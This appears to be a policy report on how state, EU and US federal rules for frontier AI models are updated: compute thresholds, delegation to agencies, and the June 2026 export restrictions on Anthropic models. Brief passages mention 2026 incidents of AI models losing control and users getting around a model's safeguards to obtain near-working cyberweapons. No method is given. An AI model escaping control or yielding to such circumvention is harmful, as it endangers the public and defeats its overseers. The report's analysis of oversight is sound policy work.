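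The agencies finished almost on time, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents their recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training and use. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

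The events of 2026 also showed a gap in the Department of Technology's yearly report, which deals with which developers and models SB 53 covers but not with what they must report. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed the law's definition of a reportable incident, so a model's loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Companies therefore probably did not have to report most of the 2026 break-ins, and Newsom asked the agencies how to cover them. The department could not have fixed the definition through its report. The definition went out of date within a year, sooner than many people would have expected for a provision that contains no technical numbers.

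So far, alarm about real incidents has done more to start an update in California than the procedure in the statute. That alarm led to a full set of proposals in two months. But legislators can't count on an alarming event that harms nobody each time a threshold needs changing. The November proposals would also make delegation harder to avoid. Legislators could write some baseline standards themselves, but they can't pass a bill every time someone has to shut down a model within hours.

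### New York gives an office power to make rules

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass changes they have negotiated with its leaders. The RAISE Act's changes, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, became law in March 2026. They replaced the entire original text with one closely modeled on SB 53 and delayed the effective date from March 2026, 90 days after the signing, to January 1, 2027.

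The replacement has some stricter terms than California's law and a different way of updating them.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
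| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can change the compute threshold | The legislature | The legislature |
| First official advice on updates | Due January 1, 2027 | Due from January 1, 2028 |

The new office reports to the state's Superintendent of Financial Services, whom the Governor appoints with the Senate's consent. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". If it finds that more disclosure would help safety and transparency, it may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples include information about what happened after a serious incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office.

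This is a delegation, but a narrow one. The compute threshold and the revenue test are in the statute, so the office can't change them by rule. It can only recommend changes in its yearly report to the Governor and legislative leaders. The first report will appear a year later than California's. If 10^26 turns out to be the wrong threshold, New York will have to amend its law, just as California would.

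The office can, however, decide some questions that affect coverage. For example, the law counts operations from "other material modifications" to a model, and the office could issue a rule explaining which modifications are material. It could also require companies to record their operations in a standard way, which would make the threshold easier to check. California's Department of Technology can't do either.

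The act says the office may "consider" additional reporting requirements. This most naturally means that the office may also impose them, since the sentence appears under the heading "rulemaking authority" and would otherwise have no effect. But a developer that objected to a new requirement could argue that the office has permission only to consider it. Legislators could have prevented this dispute by writing "adopt" instead.

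Large developers pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services divides the office's costs, including indirect costs, proportionately among them, much as it already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement must name the company's main owners and a contact person, and the company must renew it at least every two years. If a company fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day.

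This should keep the office's work from becoming occasional, as the federal nutrition reviews did after losing their core funding. The office can charge more as its work on new rules grows. Companies may reasonably complain that they can't control how much the office charges them. With only a handful of large frontier developers, each one's share could be substantial, though probably small next to the cost of training a model.

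The rulemaking power takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, and the amendments contain no clause letting the office adopt rules earlier, so it has no rules in force yet. When it starts, it will usually have to publish each proposal and take comments for at least 60 days, and the whole process takes longer. The same department formally proposed changes to its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in November 2022, revised them after receiving comments and finished in November 2023.

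At that speed, New York's office would need about as long to change a reporting rule as California's legislature needs to pass a bill and bring it into effect. Delegation still has advantages, because the office can begin in any month and doesn't have to wait for a busy or divided legislature to act. In an emergency, it can also immediately adopt a rule that lasts up to 90 days. New York's legislature can only advise on rules when it reviews them, so it would have to pass a new law to stop one.

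### How much policy a New York agency can make

State courts will decide how far the office can extend its power. *Loper Bright* and the other federal decisions on delegation do not bind them when they interpret New York law, but their own doctrine is in some ways stricter.

It comes from *Boreali v. Axelrod*, which New York's highest court decided in 1987. A state health council had banned smoking in many indoor public places under a law that let it deal with any matter affecting public health. The court agreed that smoking affects health but struck the rules down for four reasons. The council had balanced health against economic and social concerns by exempting bars and some other places. It had written its rules on a clean slate instead of filling in details of a legislative policy. The legislature had repeatedly tried to pass smoking limits and failed to agree. And the council had not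 needed special health expertise to write the rules. The court treated these as signs that an agency has moved from administering a policy to making one.

In 2014 the court used the same reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. But in 2018 it upheld the city's requirement that young children in day care be vaccinated against flu, because the legislature had given the health department specific power over vaccinations. An agency's rule is therefore much more likely to survive a court challenge if the legislature has already made the basic policy choice.

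By that standard, the office can probably require companies to send it their safety frameworks, because the act specifically mentions this. A rule on how to count operations also seems permissible, since it would fill in a detail and draw on technical expertise.

Suppose instead that the office ordered every large developer to pass a test for biological-weapons risk before releasing a model. The act requires companies to explain how they assess risks, but not to meet a particular safety standard. The office would be deciding how much risk is acceptable and weighing safety against the drawbacks of delay, with no policy from the legislature to guide it. The rule would be even harder to defend because in March 2026 the legislature removed the original RAISE Act's ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would almost certainly see the rule as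 an attempt to restore that ban by regulation.

A rule lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would fail for a simpler reason, because it would contradict the statute.

New York's office can update reporting duties by rule, but it cannot change the law's coverage or add safety tests. If legislators want the office to set tests, they will have to pass another law that states a goal and lists what the tests should cover. Under *Boreali*, they have the same reason to delegate in detail as Congress has under *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia*.

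### Colorado's two years of repairs

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and it contained no compute threshold. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using them also had to assess the effects every year, tell people about the systems, and usually let people appeal an unfavorable decision to a human.

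Polis signed the act with doubts and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. That gave them 20 months and one full regular session. A task force spent part of that time looking for changes that both companies and consumer groups could accept, but it found agreement only on some minor points. In late April 2025 the act's Senate sponsor introduced a bill to revise it, but the bill died in committee about a week later.

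Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with a gap in the state budget, and legislators tried again. They introduced several competing bills but could not agree on what the law should require or who should be liable when a system discriminated. They passed only a delay, to June 30, 2026.

Before that date, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which went from introduction to law in about two weeks. Like the original, the new law is about discrimination and consumers' rights. After a long effort to write the details into statute, the legislature delegated some of them by requiring the Attorney General to issue rules, which the 2024 act had only permitted.

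Colorado's legislature keeps more control over the Attorney General's rules than New York's legislature has over agency rules there, because Colorado's agency rules typically expire after a year unless the legislature extends them. Legislators can let a rule they dislike lapse without passing a separate law against it, although someone still has to persuade enough of them to leave it out of the yearly bill that extends the rules.

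### What two weeks in May prove

The final vote in Colorado shows that a state legislature can replace an entire AI statute in the time a federal agency might spend arranging a meeting about a proposed rule. Congress also passed the PATRIOT Act quickly, and New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act within about three months of its signing. These cases contradict the argument that statutes can't keep up with AI because bills inevitably take years.

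In all of them, though, either something had forced an agreement or someone had already negotiated one. Colorado's legislators knew that the regular session ended in mid-May and that the old law would take effect on June 30. If they had done nothing, companies would have had to comply with a statute that the state's governor had criticized. New York's leaders had settled the main changes with Hochul before she signed. The two weeks Colorado took to pass its compromise don't include the two years it took to reach one.

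A starting date for an unpopular law puts unusual pressure on legislators, because inaction immediately hurts well-organized groups. By contrast, when an outdated compute threshold fails to cover a new kind of dangerous model, the company that built the model saves money and has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know that the law doesn't cover it. To recreate Colorado's pressure, a legislature could put a sunset clause on the threshold itself, so that the law would cover every general-purpose model unless legislators chose a new number by a set date. Companies would then press for a vote, but they might well press for a number that was too high, and legislators in a hurry might accept it.

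Colorado also had an easier task than a state updating a safety law already in force. The 2024 act never took effect, so no company had to change systems it had built to comply, and no court had to decide which version applied to past decisions. Legislators did not have to predict how much computing a dangerous model would need. They still left some details to the Attorney General, and companies would need to see those rules before they knew exactly what to do.

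We can learn as much about legislative speed from the failed attempts as from the successful one. In 2025 Colorado's legislators had expert advice, a deadline and a governor who wanted changes, but they twice failed to agree on anything more than a delay. This harmed no one relying on the old rules, because none were in force. If the act had been a frontier safety law already in force, with a threshold that went out of date in 2024, the outdated threshold would have continued to apply through both failures.

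## The EU AI Act: delegated rules that legislators can block

California and New York both left the compute threshold for their legislatures to change. The European Union (EU) lets its executive, the European Commission, change the threshold in its AI Act, but either half of the EU's legislature can block the change. The two halves are the European Parliament, whose 720 members the public elects, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. *INS v. Chadha* forbids such one-chamber vetoes in the United States, but the EU's treaty expressly allows them.

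### What the treaty allows

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since 2009, allows a law to empower the Commission to supplement it or amend parts of it. A measure adopted under such a power is called a *delegated act*, and companies must obey it as they would the law itself.

The power can cover only "non-essential elements" of the law. The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in a 2012 case about an earlier form of delegation. The case concerned rules that let guards patrolling the EU's sea borders search ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The court annulled the rules because writing them meant weighing conflicting interests and interfering with fundamental rights, which it considered political choices. By that test, legislators can usually delegate the contents of a technical annex. A number that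 determines which companies a law covers is closer to being essential, so legislators should state its purpose in the law.

Each law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that EU laws contain no equivalent of the American phrase "such rules as may be necessary". Drafters use standard clauses that the EU institutions agreed on in 2016.

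Legislators may reserve the right to revoke the delegated power, to object to an individual act before it takes effect, or both. To do either, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 votes regardless of attendance. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is well over half of the governments, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither institution needs the other's agreement, and no president can veto the result.

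European legislators have a particular reason to want this power because, with few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU laws. Parliament therefore can't introduce a bill to reverse a bad delegated act. Its committees fought for a check on the Commission in the 1990s and 2000s and won a right to object in 2006, three years before Article 290 took effect.

### What the Commission may change in the AI Act

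The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Commission can change these parts by delegated act:

| Part of the Act | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Threshold for the most capable general-purpose models | Change the number of operations and add benchmarks |
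| Annex XIII | Change the criteria for designating a model individually |
| Annexes XI and XII | Change what model developers must document, and set methods for measuring it |
| Annex III | Add, change or remove high-risk uses within the areas already listed |
| Exemptions in Article 6 | Change when a system used in one of those ways escapes the high-risk rules |
| Annexes IV to VII | Update the paperwork and procedures for showing that a system complies |
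| Overlaps with product-safety laws | Limit duties that another EU law already covers |
| Annex XIV | Update the codes for the types of AI that testing bodies may assess |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the last two powers when it amended the Act in July 2026.

The Commission can't change the bans, the fines or the basic duties by delegated act. When legislators wanted to ban AI systems that produce fake nude images of real people, they had to amend the Act itself, which they did through the Omnibus.

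### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Developers of general-purpose models that the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk" must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is classified this way if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

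The threshold creates only a presumption, so the Commission can correct mistakes one model at a time. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Article 52, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to reject the argument if the developer can't substantiate it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could apply the stricter rules to it without a delegated act, and neither Parliament nor the Council could object.

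To change the threshold for everyone, the Commission has to use a delegated act. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The text mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it because ordinary developers can then afford 10^25 operations. The Act also compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models grow.

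The Commission has been slow to act. In an internal note in February 2026, it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but put off work on the criteria for designating individual models, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models would soon exceed 10^25 operations. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. On July 27, nearly two years after the Commission received the power to change the threshold, it was still 10^25. Parliament and the Council, which had just spent months amending the Act, had not changed it either.

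If the threshold is now too low, the delay mainly costs developers money and spreads the Commission's staff more thinly.

A court might be able to make the Commission act, which legislators can't do with a veto. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued with the support of Parliament and the Council. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015, but the Commission didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017. A similar lawsuit over the compute threshold would be harder to win, because the AI Act sets no deadline for changing it and the party suing would have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

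The Commission has moved faster on a related question by issuing guidelines, which Parliament and the Council can't veto. In July 2025 it advised that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. In practice, this settles a question that an American agency might have to leave to judges. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

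### Three months to object

Under Article 97 of the AI Act, most of the Commission's delegated powers last five years from August 1, 2024. They renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on the delegation nine months before the end of the term, which gives legislators about six months to decide whether to object. Under an American sunset clause, powers usually expire unless legislators renew them.

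Either institution can also revoke a power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after publication, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until a new law changed it.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member country. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months, and the act can take effect early if both confirm that they won't object.

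Suppose the Commission adopts an act raising the threshold to 10^26 on February 1, 2027, and notifies Parliament and the Council that day. They have until May 1 to object, or until August 1 if either asks for more time. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow by nearly 80 percent in three months and more than triple in six. If Parliament votes 340 to 250 to object, the act still takes effect, because the objectors are 21 votes short of an absolute majority. Even if most members prefer 3 × 10^25, they can't substitute that number. They can only reject the act and hope the Commission offers something closer to it.

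The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the banned practices or the high-risk uses, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. If it finds that the list of high-risk uses is out of date, it can usually fix the list by delegated act, but it has to propose a law to add a new ban.

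### How often legislators object

The Commission has adopted well over a thousand delegated acts since 2009. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Parliament and the Council have blocked only a small number. Several of the blocked acts concerned technical matters.

In May 2015 Parliament voted 618 to 33 against extending an exemption that let manufacturers use cadmium, a toxic metal, in lighting and screens. Members argued that the Commission had relied on outdated information, because cadmium-free televisions were already on sale. But the old exemption stayed in force until the Commission replaced it, and the Commission did not adopt a narrower one until August 2017.

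Parliament's next major objection, in September 2016, was to the format of information sheets for people buying investment products. It objected by 602 votes to 4 because it thought the sheets would mislead investors. The Commission adopted a revised version the following March, and legislators postponed the underlying law by a year.

The Council used its veto twice in 2019. In March it unanimously rejected a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Commission changed its method and issued a new list in 2020 without Saudi Arabia or the US territories. In July 2019 the Council blocked a technical standard for cars that warn each other of hazards. The standard relied on a form of Wi-Fi, and opponents feared that it would shut out newer mobile technology. Parliament had voted in April to allow the standard.

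These few objections may mean that the veto is weak. Parliament can object only by an absolute majority, which is hard to reach. When 278 members voted to object to a 2022 act that let some gas and nuclear projects count as sustainable investments, they were 75 votes short. Legislators also have only three months to understand a technical measure and build a majority against it, and few will want to spend that time on the method for counting training operations.

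The usual reply is that officials write drafts they expect legislators not to block. The Omnibus repeats a general EU commitment to give experts from Parliament and the Council all the documents and access to the drafting meetings, so both institutions have good opportunities to influence the drafts. An objection threatened at that stage might never appear in the voting record.

The Commission's response to actual objections is better evidence of whether the veto threat works than the number of vetoes, which would be low whether the threat was powerful or useless. The Commission rewrote the investment sheets and the money-laundering list after objections, so it had good reason to anticipate objections to later drafts. But the list had angered foreign governments, and the sheets affected large financial companies. An obscure change to an annex on AI documentation would probably get much less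 attention.

### A delegated act, a code and a new law

A delegated act should be much faster than legislation, but recent examples show little difference.

| | Delegated act on green investment | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 31, 2021: draft sent to experts | September 30, 2024: drafting began | November 19, 2025: Commission proposal |
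| Main decision | March 9, 2022: Commission adopted it | July 10, 2025: experts finished the text | May 7, 2026: negotiators reached a deal |
| Finish | July 15, 2022: publication | August 1, 2025: Commission approved it | July 27, 2026: entry into force |
| Time taken | 6.5 months | 10 months | A little over 8 months |
| Who could block it | Parliament or the Council | The Commission | Parliament or the Council |

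The *code of practice* gives developers of general-purpose models a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly a thousand participants and finished about two months after the Act's deadline. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

One of the code's commitments concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets that commitment and turns it into a checklist. Such reports can affect what companies do without a change to the code. The Commission has also had leverage over developers since August 2, 2026, because it can restrict access to the EU market and fine them up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15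 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Revising the code should take much less time than writing the first version, and the Commission can encourage a revision whenever the science changes. But Parliament and the Council can't veto the code. The Commission decides whether it is adequate, taking "utmost account" of advice from a board of national representatives. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act, on the grounds that the code has only limited legal effect. For AI tests, the code is probably the fastest of the three routes, and elected legislators have the least control over it.

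The Omnibus was the slowest to start, but it was quick for legislation. It took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, well under the median time Cato reports for a major American rule. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature.

The Council agreed on its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament on March 26, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but could not agree on how the Act should apply to products that other safety laws already cover, according to a later Mondaq article. They reached a deal on May 7, which Parliament approved on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The amending law entered into force on July 27, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

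The EU's legislators, like Colorado's, had a deadline. Without a new law, the rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply on August 2, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. Updating the compute threshold has no such deadline, so the Omnibus is weak evidence that ordinary legislation could keep it current. The final stage of a delegated act is at least predictable, because the objection period can't last more than six months, but the Commission can take as long as it likes to decide whether to start one.

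### What the Omnibus changed

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

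The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but it required the Commission to adopt more delegated acts. One set, due by August 2, 2027, must specify where other product laws can replace duties under the AI Act. Another must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law and apply by August 2, 2028. Because these dates are firm, a government suing over a delay would have an easier case than it would with the compute threshold.

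According to AI Law Wiki, consumer groups complained that the Omnibus weakened important protections, while CCIA and another industry group called it a missed opportunity to simplify the law further. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". That is fair for the high-risk rules, where the biggest change was the starting date, but a little harsh overall, since the new bans are substantial.

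### Late standards and who answers for them

The high-risk rules set broad goals, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leave the engineering details to *harmonised standards*. These are voluntary, but once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many of the experts on their committees work for companies.

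The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement, but public authorities were late too. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2, 2026, but it did not open a consultation on drafts until May 19, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. When FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out after the Omnibus, several member countries had still not appointed the authorities that would supervise the rules. Companies in those countries would not have known which authority to deal with even if the standards had been finished.

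The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards or other help was available, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Under that plan, the Commission would have controlled the timing, up to a final deadline in the law. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the rules start, and the Commission can't change the dates. But if the standards are late again, only another law can postpone the rules.

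Voters cannot remove the people who write the standards. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public had a right to free access to several of them. The Commission is accountable for its decision to recognize a standard, and it can refuse or withdraw recognition. Parliament or a member country can ask it to do so, but neither can block a standard directly. Parliament therefore has less power over how a private committee defines "accuracy" than over an annex on documentation.

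If no suitable standard is ready in time, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, which have a similar legal effect. It would adopt them under the supervision of a committee of national governments, as an *implementing act*, which is a measure for applying a law uniformly. Parliament could object that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but it couldn't block the specifications. The Commission would at least be clearly responsible for them, but it would need enough engineers to do work that the standards bodies failed to finish in two years.

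## The 2026 federal restrictions on AI models under existing law

By the summer of 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, and no federal statute expressly let an official stop a company from releasing one. In June the executive branch nevertheless used a 2018 export law to force two of the most advanced models off the market within hours. It then influenced who could use a third by asking its developer to hold back.

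### A review that companies could decline

On June 2 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details.

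The NSA director can change this threshold at any time without publishing anything, so no other AI threshold is easier to update. It is also based on what a model can do, so training methods that need less compute would not undermine it as they undermine the threshold of 10^26 operations. But developers can't read it, so they have to ask the government whether they are covered.

The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or approval before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that officials had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21 about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to relay the industry's fear that a voluntary review would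 turn into licensing. The final version cut the review from 90 days to 30.

### Ninety minutes on a Friday evening

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
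| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The White House says the review framework is finished but does not publish it |

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models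 off for everyone.

Anthropic had already cooperated with the kind of review the order describes. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it gave officials a preview of the model before release and worked with them to reduce the risks. The preview did not protect Anthropic from a later ban.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions on the models in stages. On June 26 he let organizations on an attached list use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. These promises may affect its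 future models, but outsiders can't tell how much.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Nobody has identified a license requirement or formal order behind the request. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) says the episode answered whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was adopting an industry-wide policy.

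### A broad power with a built-in shortcut

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The act does not define "emerging" or "foundational", or require the department to do so, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg points out in *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

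Congress wrote a public procedure for identifying these technologies, including a notice and comment period. But the next subsection in the U.S. Code allows "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export requires a license. Commerce does this with an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that takes effect at once. It had used such letters fairly often to stop American companies from sending chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

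The act also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Unlike the EPA in the Navistar case, Commerce therefore doesn't have to show good cause for skipping public comment.

Congress kept one check for itself by requiring the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so Commerce probably did not have to tell the committees anything. Under the 1997 law on fast computers, a President had to report to Congress and wait just to change one number, while here a Cabinet secretary used a letter to bring an entire kind of product under control.

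### Whether using a model is an export

The 2018 act is broad, but that does not settle whether it covers people who type questions into a model. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic's users send prompts and receive answers, but they never receive the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work.

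Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count on its own, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The letter also invoked a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about.

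Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government plausibly has the authority to impose the restrictions. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and that information could include a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon. This definition would more easily justify controlling some of a model's answers than banning all use of the model. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

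The text better supports the critics on ordinary users and the government on foreign employees who handle the weights, but it may be hard to get a court to decide. The exemption does not mention constitutional claims, and judges will normally hear those, as well as claims that an official acted entirely outside a statute. Both are harder to win than an ordinary challenge to an agency's reasoning. *Loper Bright* may help challengers less than usual, because it rests on one of the judicial-review sections from which the export law is exempt. The major questions doctrine might not help them either, since the Supreme Court has never applied it to national security. The National Academies explained that under an earlier export law, companies could obtain review of penalties much more easily than of administrative decisions. A developer that wants a full hearing may therefore have to disobey first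 and risk the penalties.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not an export and that Fable is protected as informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. A judge could still hear the case if the dispute seemed likely to recur, as the Supreme Court did with the FCC's quarterly charges. But even a successful lawsuit would come late. This restriction lasted 18 days, and the Court took until February 2026 to reject tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025.

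### Licensing without a license

Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing. His Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. He made the fuller case earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step creates a licensing system, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. The ban on Anthropic's models then made it risky for any developer to refuse a "voluntary" request. Conner also worries about favoritism, since officials could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

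The Center for American Progress is a liberal group. The Foundation for American Innovation has quite different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as involuntary licensing in practice.

The best evidence for this reading comes from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls. In July, a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). Given that threat, the review is voluntary only to a limited degree.

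Even "licensing" may be too generous a term, because license applicants can usually read the requirements and appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. In June, the government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is evidence against a general system but makes the treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were still in court over it.

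### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration says it acted because of a real danger. Sacks says a trusted partner of both sides showed that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. An unnamed official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), which was that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

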